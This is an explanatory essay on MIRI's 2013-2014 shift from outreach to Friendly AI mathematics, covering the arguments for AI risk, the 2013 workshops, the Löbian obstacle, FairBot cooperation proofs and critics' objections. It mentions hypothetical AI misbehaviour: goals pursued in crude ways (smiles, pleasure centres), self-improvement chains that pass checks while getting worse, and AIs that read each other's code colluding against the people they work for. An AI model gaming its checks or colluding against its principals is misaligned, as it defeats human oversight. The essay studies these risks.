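# MIRI's Mid-2014 Strategic Plan and Its Research Priorities

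## How MIRI turned from public outreach to mathematics, 2000 to April 2013

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than humans. On 11 June 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, published *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), about a thousand words on MIRI's plans for the next 6 to 12 months. He chose mainly to put more effort into mathematics that might one day make such an AI safe. MIRI would do less public outreach and, after finishing a few pending projects, less "strategic research", the study of how AI is likely to develop and which actions now would improve the outcome. Muehlhauser left most of both kinds of work to others, chiefly three groups with university ties: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research group at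 Oxford; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge; and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), newly formed around researchers at MIT.

MIRI had made this turn fourteen months earlier, in April 2013. Muehlhauser wrote in 2014 that his reasons were "largely the same". Those reasons start from a view of what a very intelligent machine would do if nobody took special care in building it.

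### Friendly AI and the case for worry

In those years MIRI called a safe superintelligence "Friendly AI"; most researchers now call the problem of building one "alignment". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who co-founded the institute, defined a Friendly AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) as one that makes real-world plans in pursuit of goals and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, because such a safeguard fails as the AI improves. By April 2013 MIRI was using a tighter wording, "a stably self-improving AI with humane values" (MIRI, 2013). "Stably" is the most important word in it, because an AI that rewrites its own code has to keep the same goals through every rewrite.

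MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) uses five claims to argue that an AI would not be Friendly by default. The first, the "intelligence explosion", is that a sufficiently smart AI could improve its own algorithms, or buy or steal computing time, and reinvest the gains so fast that it reached very high intelligence in a short time. The second is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* summarizes as the claim that an agent's final goals and its level of intelligence are independent of each other. This thesis does not by itself imply danger, since it allows for an AI that loves people as well as one that wants only paperclips. The danger comes from the third claim, that almost any goal requires matter and energy, so even an AI with no dislike of humans has a use for the atoms they consist of.

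The remaining two claims concern human values. The first is that they are complex. Even the shortest exact description of them would be long, so nobody should expect an AI to end up with them by accident. The second is that they are fragile. MIRI held that a goal system 90 percent right could lose nearly everything of value, just as dialing nine of the ten digits in a phone number correctly does not reach somebody who is 90 percent like the person you wanted. Much of the pessimism comes from these two claims, for which MIRI cited only writing by its own staff. For the other three, it could also cite philosophers and computer scientists elsewhere.

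MIRI concluded that programmers could not give an AI good goals by writing down a list of good things, because an AI with the goal of making people happy might turn their pleasure centres up to maximum. Even with the right goals, the rest of the system had to be clean enough to preserve them through "a billion sequential self-modifications". Nobody could describe how to do this, even with infinite computing power. Because even well-meaning developers did not know how, the institute put its effort into research instead of into stopping malicious ones.

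### From one researcher to a conference and a website

Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Accounts of the founders' purpose conflict. The staff wrote in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that they had argued since 2000 that self-improving AI was an existential risk, meaning a threat to human survival. According to MIRI (2024), the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and they turned to the safety problem only around 2003.

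The less flattering version is easier to believe, partly because Yudkowsky had told much the same story long before. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalled that in 2001 he still thought of Friendly AI as something one does "just to be sure". Some time after 2002, he came to see intelligence as a process that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He realized that such a process would steer towards whatever goal its makers had put in, and concluded that his own 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools. The newsletter still had some basis, since Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that failure at Friendly AI could do unlimited harm.

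Until 2004 the institute "was just Eliezer Yudkowsky", as Muehlhauser put it in MIRI's *2013 in Review*. Then it began to grow, and by 2006 most of its work was outreach. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Tyler Emerson became its first executive director in March 2004, the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and the first Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, took place at Stanford in May 2006. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on clear reasoning, known as the Sequences, and in February 2009 he started the website Less Wrong with them as its initial content.

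The essays were partly a way of finding staff. In April 2003 Yudkowsky had told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. By the time of the Singularity Institute's 2011 *Strategic Plan*, the Summit drew about 1,000 people a year and Less Wrong drew more than 100,000 visitors a month.

Research played a smaller part. In its fundraising appeal *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), MIRI counted more than 30 research papers to date. Muehlhauser's later list of work published on Friendly AI itself from 2000 to 2012 was much shorter, with a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three "somewhat technical" papers. He added that Yudkowsky had done far more work than he had published. When Muehlhauser took questions as the new director, one questioner told him in *How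 are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor* that "essentially no academics" believed the institute was doing high-quality research.

### Shedding the other work

Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. He wrote in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012) that the institute had been "in pretty bad shape". Two employees had stolen about $119,000 from it two years before he arrived. The August 2011 plan put open problems in Friendly AI first among its long-term strategies, but two of its four near-term priorities were still outreach and the Summit. That made sense given the leaders' belief, stated in the plan, that no other organization was dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

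The same plan included the idea of moving rationality training to a separate organization so that the institute could concentrate on Friendly AI. This happened in 2012 with the launch of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning and decision-making. Muehlhauser described the spin-off as part of "trimming" the institute down to research. He said donors were anxious for that shift and that he had been "fighting for" it since he became director.

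In December 2012 Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education company, acquired the Summit. The institute set aside most of the proceeds for a future team of Friendly AI researchers. Its staff described the result of twelve years of movement-building as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". They argued that the institute now had enough supporters that it could hire qualified researchers if it had the money.

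The sale also required a new name, to end confusion between two organizations with "Singularity" in their names. MIRI (2013) announced its choice on 30 January and explained that it had picked a bland name because researchers had said in market research that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" one. A month later, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) introduced a website with research at the front of its home page.

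So MIRI was well into its retreat from outreach before it wrote the 2013 strategy. The choice of technical over strategic research was more recent. Muehlhauser later said he had favoured strategic research until the beginning of 2013.

### The strategy of April 2013

MIRI published the strategy on 13 April 2013, after dozens of hours of planning and with input from more than twenty outside advisers. Muehlhauser wanted to cut outreach partly because it was unclear that more of it would achieve much, though he gave no figures. His other reason was that FHI was doing more outreach on the subject and CSER was starting to, and both had a university prestige that MIRI could not match. CSER had already drawn a burst of press coverage in November 2012.

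He then sorted MIRI's past research into three kinds. Expository research clearly explains what experts already know but have left in conversations and mailing-list archives. Strategic research covers forecasting and the choice of interventions. Friendly AI research deals with the design of the AI itself, and he split its open problems into two types. "Philosophy problems" are still too confusing to state crisply. His example was how to extrapolate human values, or work out what people would want if they knew and understood more. "Math problems" can be stated exactly, and his example was the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty an agent that reasons by formal proof has in trusting a successor that uses the same proof system.

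MIRI hoped that the philosophy problems would all turn into math problems in time. Muehlhauser had respectable precedents: Claude Shannon had done this for information, Andrei Kolmogorov for complexity, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for rational choice. But these successes don't show how many attempts to turn philosophical questions into math have failed, and an attempt to do so for the extrapolation of human values could fail too.

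Expository work was the easiest to drop. It had been useful, mainly because thousands of people read it on MIRI's website and staff sent it to dozens of new contacts each month. But a survey of proposals for handling AI risk and Bostrom's book on superintelligence were both forthcoming, and Muehlhauser doubted that the further explanations MIRI could easily fund would add much.

Strategic research was a harder decision, because Muehlhauser thought good work of this kind had high value. One staff researcher, Carl Shulman, was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and Yudkowsky had given it most of January to March. It would still get a minority of the research budget. The first reason was that more money would buy little of it, since very few people had the necessary knowledge and analytic ability. Others struggled to catch up because nobody had written up most of the existing analysis clearly.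 But MIRI was also cutting back on expository research, which would have helped them catch up. Muehlhauser was counting on Bostrom's book to provide some of that help.

The second reason was comparative advantage. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of Friendly AI, and MIRI had become a hub for such research by hosting workshops. This is plausible, but the advantage rested largely on Yudkowsky, who at the end of 2013 was the only researcher among MIRI's five full-time staff.

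The third was that mathematics attracts academics' attention more easily. Strategic research on AI crosses disciplines, is necessarily speculative, and depends on assumptions that other researchers may not share, such as the orthogonality thesis. A mathematician with the right background can grasp a well-posed problem quickly and enjoy working on it without caring about AI risk. Muehlhauser gave the example of MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), which the institute had posted in March. The draft presents a way around Alfred Tarski's classical theorem that no sufficiently expressive formal language can define its own truth. Within hours of its posting, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had read it and commented on it, as had several other professional mathematicians.

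One paper is limited evidence, but the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), a Less Wrong post about the same result, supports Muehlhauser's claim. One reader noticed that the main theorem was trivial as stated, and the team corrected the wording error that had caused this. Another, encouraged by the interest from Gowers and the mathematician John Baez, now thought MIRI more likely to attract talented people. A third found the mathematics interesting but could not see its relevance to AI safety. If mathematicians can take up a problem without sharing MIRI's concerns, their interest is not evidence that the problem matters for those concerns.

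Muehlhauser preferred mathematics to Friendly AI philosophy because good philosophy was also hard to buy and slow to win over academics.

He was in no hurry to hire, partly because of money and partly because he wanted to learn cheaply how to produce this kind of research before committing to salaries. A workshop for four to eight people cost about $5,000, and MIRI could vary the format and guests each time. The workshops were modeled on a one-week trial in November 2012, where four people, including Yudkowsky, had produced the core of the result that Gowers read. MIRI would also host visiting fellows, and Yudkowsky would write up open problems for outside mathematicians to work on. MIRI might hire new researchers once it had evidence about what worked.

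### Muehlhauser's own reasons

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky supported the change for slightly different reasons. Both explained their reasons in an October 2013 discussion with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two critics with technical backgrounds, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy published the discussion as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

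Yudkowsky said that civilization was not handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so the mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of handing safety results, decades later, to a careless project about to build a general AI. He thought the builders would need to have worked with far more concern for safety from the start.

Muehlhauser said that his own expectations were more spread out, and his reasons were more varied. He agreed that someone had to start on the technical problems because nobody else would. But he also thought that some strategic questions could be answered only by people trying to design a Friendly AI. For example, he thought nobody would find out "from a philosopher's chair" how many of the possible AIs that narrowly miss being Friendly would be worse than an AI that turns the world into paperclips.

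He also believed that technical problems attracted stronger thinkers than strategic ones did, and he wanted those people to work on both. He was already recruiting workshop participants into a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Muehlhauser also cited the attention from academics and said that other organizations had taken over MIRI's earlier work. CFAR now handled rationality training, FHI handled strategic research, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, handled community building.

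Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser would therefore judge success differently. Yudkowsky needed the mathematics to end up in a working AI, built by MIRI or by someone equally careful. Muehlhauser could consider it partly worthwhile if it brought able people to the subject and taught them something about the strategic picture, even if no one ever built anything from the theorems.

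## The trial year: workshops and mathematics, April 2013 to May 2014

MIRI had put off hiring until it knew how to produce Friendly AI research cheaply, and workshops were its main way of finding out. It held five in 2013.

| Workshop | Length | Participants | Subject | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 weeks | 12 | As many open problems as possible | Progress on the Löbian obstacle, robust cooperation and a probabilistic theory of truth |
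| July | 1 week | 8 | Agents that reason about themselves | A result that participant Abram Demski wrote up in a blog post |
| September | 1 week | 11 | Decision theory | New toy problems and extensions of robust cooperation |
| November (Oxford) | 1 week | 11 | Same as July | Groundwork for December |
| December | 1 week | 13 | Same as July | Seven technical reports |

Only five people stayed for all three weeks in April, but the meeting went well enough that MIRI planned more workshops with fewer people and narrower subjects. By MIRI's count, 35 researchers attended at least one workshop. Fifteen had a PhD, nine of them in mathematics, and three held a university post at assistant professor level or above. Most were graduate students, postdocs or independent researchers.

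MIRI opened applications in June and had received 227 serious ones by the end of the year. It judged 60 of them promising and still had 47 to process. Of the 60 promising applicants, 23 came to a workshop, and about half of those 23 had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI. MIRI also published a list of recommended courses, and one reader, Nate Soares, used it to learn enough mathematics to attend a workshop that same year.

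Muehlhauser wrote that, in his subjective impression, MIRI had produced about as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as in 2000 to 2012 combined, and possibly more. This was a low bar, because the institute had published little technical work before then. He added that if unpublished work counted, Yudkowsky alone had done far more in the earlier period than MIRI and its workshops did in 2013.

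In MIRI's review of its operations, Muehlhauser admitted that the institute had no metrics that tracked its goals well. The goals were hard to measure, administrative improvements had taken up the executives' time, and he had set no deadlines for developing better metrics. MIRI could therefore count participants and papers, but whether the papers brought anyone closer to a safe AI was a matter of judgement that depends on the mathematics itself. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains outside reviews, but they concern later work. The June 2014 plan named two mathematical problems, the Löbian obstacle and robust cooperation.

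### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, a mathematician then at Google, described the obstacle in a June 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it builds successors that share its important properties, and those successors do the same. The draft concerns agents that act only on formal proof.

Let T be a formal system that includes Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. T can express claims about its own proofs, because a number can encode a proof. Write □P for the sentence "there is a proof of P in T". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved the following:

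> If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove □P → P only for the sentences P that it already proves. This is surprising because anyone who relies on T believes that whatever T proves is true, and so might expect T to prove □P → P for every sentence P. But if T proved, for example, that "0 = 1" is true if it is provable, then T would also prove "0 = 1" and be worthless.

An agent that performs an action only if T proves the action safe might consider building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

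1. The agent cannot check the successor's future actions one by one. The successor will be smarter, and will think of things that the agent has not.
2. It therefore needs a general argument: whatever the successor does, it will first have proved safe in T, so whatever it does will be safe.
3. The agent can establish the first half by reading the successor's code. If the successor performs action *b*, then □(*b* is safe).
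4. To get from there to "*b* is safe", T has to prove □(*b* is safe) → (*b* is safe), and has to do so for every possible *b*.
5. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every possible action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

So if T is reliable, the agent cannot complete step 4. It can still approve particular actions that it can prove safe on its own, but then it gains little from having a smarter successor.

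An obvious fix is to give the agent a stronger system than its successor. Let T₁ be T plus, for every sentence P, an axiom that if T proves P, then P is true. An agent using T₁ can complete step 4 for a successor that uses plain T. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, so an agent using T₂ can trust a successor that uses T₁, and so on. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* states the general result that an agent can formally trust only a successor whose reasoning system is strictly weaker than its own. Each generation can therefore prove less than its parent, which is the opposite of self-improvement. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ also reaches plain T after a hundred generations and can then approve no further successor in this way. Starting with a stronger system only delays this.

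Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a way to keep such a descending chain going forever, which they called the "infinite waterfall". Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who attended the April workshop, worked on another approach, which leaves the strength of the system as an unspecified parameter. MIRI still regarded the problem as open.

### Robust cooperation

Löb's theorem is an obstacle to self-trust, but it helps two programs cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating.

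Game theorists had known since the 1980s that if the players are programs that can read each other's source code, a program could safely cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. But such a program defects even against a copy whose code differs trivially.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano Arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves no falsehoods, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it. It is less obvious what two FairBots do against each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation.

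The two FairBots cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev had first shown in an unpublished draft. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1", and let □ now mean provability in Peano Arithmetic.

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A, so Peano Arithmetic proves □A → B. For the same reason it proves □B → A.
2. Suppose there is a proof of "A and B". Then there are proofs of A and of B separately, and by step 1 both B and A are true. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
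3. This is exactly the condition in Löb's theorem. Peano Arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".
4. Each FairBot finds the proof it was searching for, and both cooperate.

The argument doesn't require the programs to have the same code. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do some that use different formal systems.

FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could defect and take 3 points. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator. It has to look for the extra proof in a stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, because without that axiom it could not prove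 that another program's search for a proof will fail.

The programs in these proofs are idealized because they can search through infinitely many proofs, whereas a real program has to stop. Barasz and colleagues expected versions with a limit on proof length to behave the same way if the limit was high enough.

### A probabilistic theory of truth

*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, the paper that had interested Gowers, offered a possible way round Löb's theorem. MIRI credited it to Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. A language that can call its own sentences true or false runs into the liar paradox, "this sentence is false". The four replaced truth with probability, and let the language contain a symbol P for the probabilities that the system assigns. If the system gives a sentence a probability strictly between *a* and *b*, it assigns probability 1 to the statement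 that the sentence's probability under P lies between *a* and *b*. The system can therefore describe its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness, and giving up exactness is enough to avoid contradiction. The paper proves that such an assignment of probabilities exists, but gives no method for computing one. Muehlhauser listed this work as one possible route to solving the tiling problem.

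### The dispute over relevance

Late in 2013 Muehlhauser asked on Less Wrong, in *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, why nobody had found this theory earlier, since the ideas behind it went back to the 1940s. He answered that neglected areas of theory contain many easy discoveries. Steinhardt, who had already questioned MIRI's strategy that October, replied that MIRI had oversold the result and misunderstood the context of its own research. He gave two counterexamples to the claim that Löb's theorem matters for AI: humans predict their own future behaviour reasonably well without solving the problem it raises, and computer scientists routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method can do this for every program. He was also unimpressed by the work on robust cooperation, where he thought progress was easy because MIRI had invented the kind of decision theory it was studying.

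Fallenstein called the example of program analysis "pretty terrible". The impossibility of verifying every program was never the problem, since an AI could restrict itself to modifications that it can verify. Steinhardt similarly proposed that the AI could choose new decision procedures that are simple enough to check, or accept only modifications that come with a proof of safety. Fallenstein answered that MIRI had started with this idea. People find the scheme reassuring because they infer that a modification with a proof of safety really is safe, but the AI cannot make that inference about its own proof system. It would need to do so because the first AI in a long series could not examine the design of the millionth, and would have to rely on the general principle that safe AIs build only safe AIs.

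This answers the point about program analysis only if the AI needs something close to formal proof, which Fallenstein thought it did. If a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tried to make itself superintelligent through billions of small changes, Fallenstein expected it either to lose its values on the way or to stop because ordinary reasoning could not make it confident enough. Steinhardt accepted, with some hedging, that this was their main disagreement. He thought some form of reasoning closer to human thought than to logic would probably be safe enough, and he wanted a concrete example of a system running into the obstacle. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, since nobody knew how to write down a general AI.

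Christiano, who had come up with the probabilistic theory, defended it more mildly. He agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated its significance and rated his own work "plausibly but not obviously a significant contribution". But he thought Steinhardt had missed that no formal framework captured reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", and that the fact that humans can reason this way does not explain how it works. Muehlhauser said he cited the theory as one of the best results of the first workshops and could not yet tell whether it was a breakthrough in logic. He also quoted Christiano's remark that nobody expected the world to end because an AI could not handle the Löbian obstacle. On this view, the obstacle is a precise test for theories of self-reflection.

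Christiano's position is easier to defend than Fallenstein's because it does not assume that future AIs will work by formal proof. But it is a weaker argument for MIRI's priorities, because it shows that there is something about self-reflection that nobody understands, but not that Löb's theorem is the best place to start or that a safe AI depends on the answer.

### The two problems since then

Research on trust in successors has moved away from pure proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's *Understanding Trust* (2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong had not shown that such agents preserve their properties. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions of "updateless" decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy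 that looked best before it made its observations. The obstacle remains for agents that rely on proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among the formal limits on AI that improves itself, and offers only approximate trust over a limited period.

In the 2013 thread, someone replying on MIRI's behalf said strongly self-modifying systems were at least 15 years away. AI agents already propose changes to their own code and prompts, and an automated "gate", which can be a set of tests, a model that scores outputs or an automated reviewer, decides whether to accept them. Steinhardt was therefore right that practical systems would not have to work by formal proof. But *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs an update that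 checks whether the gate will accept that update, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected.

This theorem does not rule out Steinhardt's proposal, because a gate can still be safe if it rejects some good updates. Another result by Moser and colleagues is closer to what worried Fallenstein. A gate that tests each update for a limited time can guarantee improvement on that test, but they constructed a series of updates in which the test score rises at every step while true performance falls. Checking each step is therefore not enough to keep a long chain of successors from getting worse, even when no formal proof is involved.

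Critch (2016) extended the mathematics of robust cooperation in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. He adapted Löb's theorem to programs that search only proofs up to a certain length, and concluded that two such FairBots cooperate if the limit is high enough. The published proof had a gap that went unnoticed for years, until the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found it while checking a list of open problems, as the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) recounts in *Math for AI safety*. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026, and other researchers have since proved a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. How high the limit has to be is still an open question.

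In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) also determined what happens when a limited FairBot meets its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. They showed that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices, and since no program can exploit FairBot, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. The same symmetry implies that two of the mirror-image programs defect against each other once their limits are high enough. Mutual cooperation between FairBots thus depends on what each program tries to prove, as well as on their ability to read each other's code.

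*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper on multi-agent machine learning, also uses FairBot outside this specialty. This partly answers Steinhardt's complaint that nobody else studied such things. It is less clear whether the result makes AI safer. Levine points out that AIs able to read each other's code might also cooperate against the people they work for.

### What Muehlhauser learned

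Muehlhauser thought the workshops and the write-ups of open problems had met all three of their goals. They had produced concrete progress, introduced many new researchers to the subject, and turned up job candidates, two of whom MIRI expected to hire in the first half of 2014. But the new researchers did less independent work afterward than he had hoped.

He blamed this partly on the participants' inexperience. They were bright, but almost all were under 30 and had few publications. He thought more experienced people would know more of the related results and be better at writing papers for peer review.

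He had also found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described, and concluded that outsiders could take up many of these problems as ordinary logic or computer science. Yet most of the new progress had come from people thinking explicitly about Friendly AI. Others, he said, could work all day on something very close to what MIRI cared about and produce nothing of value to it. This weakens one reason for the 2013 strategy, which was that mathematicians could contribute without caring about AI risk. Mathematicians could become interested, as Gowers had, but in the first year their interest did not produce much of what MIRI needed.

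The top researchers Muehlhauser hoped to work with most often complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or that understanding it took more effort than they were willing to spend. Better explanations took a long time to write. The draft on the Löbian obstacle had taken about two months of researchers' time, so MIRI tried a quicker method. Yudkowsky posted rough notes to a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and others turned them into readable posts, the first of which appeared in December 2013. MIRI had cut back on expository research in April, but it now hoped to hire more people who could explain its mathematics.

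## The plan of June 2014 and the case against it

By June 2014 the workshops had brought MIRI two new researchers, and Muehlhauser thought it was "time to scale". His goals for the next 6 to 12 months were, in this order, to produce more Friendly AI research, recruit more people to do it, and raise money for both.

Muehlhauser expected others to take over most of what MIRI was giving up. For outreach he now counted on Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, writers such as James Barrat, and the three university groups. CSER and FLI would help with strategic research only "if they hire researchers", as he wrote in MIRI's plan, so he expected FHI to do most of that work for the time being.

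### What MIRI planned to do

Newcomers had struggled to contribute at the 2013 workshops, so MIRI planned to hold research workshops mostly or only for "veterans", people who had long followed the work. It also planned to invite individual researchers for a few days to work on problems they already knew, and to give its own staff time to work alone and together. This was a sensible way to get more theorems, but the earlier workshops had also brought in new people, so MIRI now needed other ways to recruit.

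| Recruiting tactic | Status in June 2014 | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of the technical agenda | Planned | A written account to help potential researchers engage with the problems |
| Tutorials | Planned | Lectures in many cities, perhaps with one- or two-day teaching workshops |
| Book of Yudkowsky's Sequences | Planned | The strongest contributors so far had read these essays |
| SPARC | Continuing | Funding for a summer programme for gifted high-school students, led by Christiano |
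| MIRIx | Continuing | Funding for workshops that other people organized |
| Cash prizes | Possible | For example, for a certain kind of solution to the Löbian obstacle |
| Advertisements | Possible | In magazines that mathematicians and computer scientists read |
| Work with UC Berkeley | Under discussion | A way for researchers to collaborate with MIRI from inside a leading university |

The case for the book was weaker than it looks. Muehlhauser had noticed that the people who contributed most had read the Sequences and been influenced by them, and he thought this helped their research. But Yudkowsky had written the Sequences partly to attract staff, so many of the top contributors would probably have read them even if they did nothing for their mathematics.

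Most of these activities would help create a research field as well as fill jobs at MIRI. Where these goals conflicted sharply, Muehlhauser put recruiting first. He thought Friendly AI research was best done as a full-time career with few distractions, and only MIRI offered such careers. MIRI had also improved its job offer. But it was the only employer partly because the field barely existed, and a professor who took up the subject could have trained students and created posts elsewhere. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) describes its core goal since early 2013 as helping to create a new field of research, which is hard to reconcile with putting its own vacancies first.

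MIRI set a "stretch" fundraising goal of $1.7 million for 2014. It had already raised about a tenth of that through SV Gives, a one-day charity drive in Silicon Valley on 6 May, which brought in about $110,000 in donations and $61,000 in matching funds and prizes. Most of the rest would have to come from existing supporters through the usual summer and winter drives, because Muehlhauser expected neither new donors nor large grants before 2015. He was also pessimistic about corporate sponsors, since MIRI's work had little near-term commercial use. He wanted to hire a full-time director of development and to learn what it would take to win large grants later.

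### "Tested and validated"

Muehlhauser justified the expansion by saying that MIRI had "tested and validated" its new focus since April 2013. As evidence, he said that the research had gone well, the university groups were succeeding at outreach, and AI researchers were starting to ask for a technical agenda.

Muehlhauser concluded from the research progress that the agenda was "highly tractable" and that more researchers would produce more progress. This was his own judgement, and he called his review of 2013 "personal and qualitative". He explained in MIRI's account of that year that, for most of the review, he counted as Friendly AI research whatever Yudkowsky considered to be so. Yudkowsky had also described most of the problems, and Muehlhauser cited no outside assessment of whether solving them mattered.

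MIRI's choice of problems also makes it hard to infer tractability from this progress. In the October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky said he valued the Löbian obstacle because it was "crisp enough" for other people to work on. He thought it entirely possible that a future theory of AI would never run into it. If MIRI chose its problems partly because people could make progress on them, that progress is little evidence that the problems it had set aside as too confusing, such as extrapolating human values, were tractable. Adding researchers would not necessarily produce more results either, since newcomers had found it so hard to contribute.

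Muehlhauser wrote that FHI, CSER and FLI had had "substantial" success at outreach, helped by their university affiliations and impressive advisory boards, but he gave no figures or examples. Even if he was right, it followed only that MIRI could reduce its outreach, not that mathematics was the best use of the time and money saved.

The evidence of demand from AI researchers was second-hand. Muehlhauser wrote that "we've heard" researchers were asking what the technical agenda was and what they and their students could do about it. He credited the outreach groups and Russell's conversations at AI conferences, but did not name the researchers or say how many there were. His own experience had been less encouraging. In January 2014 he told Steinhardt that AI researchers would guess that human-level AI was 300 years away and then decline to read anything on the question. Researchers may have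 become more interested by June, but asking for a technical agenda did not mean they wanted MIRI's.

Muehlhauser had better evidence of demand for strategic research, which MIRI was about to do less of. In MIRI's review of its 2013 strategic and expository work, he wrote that experienced professors were "not yet knocking down our door" to ask which papers on superintelligence strategy they could write, but that many graduate students were.

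He did have a reason to cut it. The easily gathered evidence about the long-term future of AI had mostly run out, and he thought it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to get a "2:1 Bayesian update" on one important question, enough to move someone from even odds to a probability of two-thirds. Explaining existing ideas and interviewing experts achieved more for the effort. Each interview took a few hours of staff time, compared with 10 to 60 hours for an in-depth analysis. But he also thought that the strategic and expository work of 2013 had largely met its goals. The trial year had therefore shown that MIRI could produce mathematics, but not that the mathematics was more valuable than the work it was displacing.

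### Whether safety has to come first

The critics at the October 2013 meeting doubted the premises behind the mathematics. Steinhardt was then a computer science graduate student at Stanford, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. They and Karnofsky asked why designers had to build safety into an AI from the beginning.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons. The first was that an AI that rewrites its own code could ruin its goals with a single bad change. The second was that a good record in tests would not carry over to superintelligence. He accepted statistical evidence when each new case comes from the same source as the old ones, like repeated draws from a barrel, but with superintelligence too much would be different. For example, an AI with the goal of producing smiles might at first be able to get them only by making people happy. Its programmers could see it make people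 happy 10,000 times, but once it was powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly, it would cover the world with them.

Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. An AI that could make people smile would need a detailed understanding of people, and they thought it strange that anyone would give such an AI so crude a goal. Steinhardt added that the world changes constantly, so an AI that could not cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would fully understand the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers would be the ones who had misunderstood its goal. He argued that when an AI holds a false belief, its predictions fail and "reality bites back", but that nothing comparable happens when it has the wrong goal.

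This answers Steinhardt's point about change, which concerns competence, but it does not settle how much of the AI designers must build with safety in mind. Yudkowsky made some concessions on that question. He would accept a vision system based on ordinary statistical learning as part of a Friendly AI, and he wanted rigour mainly in the parts that choose actions and modify the system. But he thought nobody could add a safe architecture to a finished AI built without such care.

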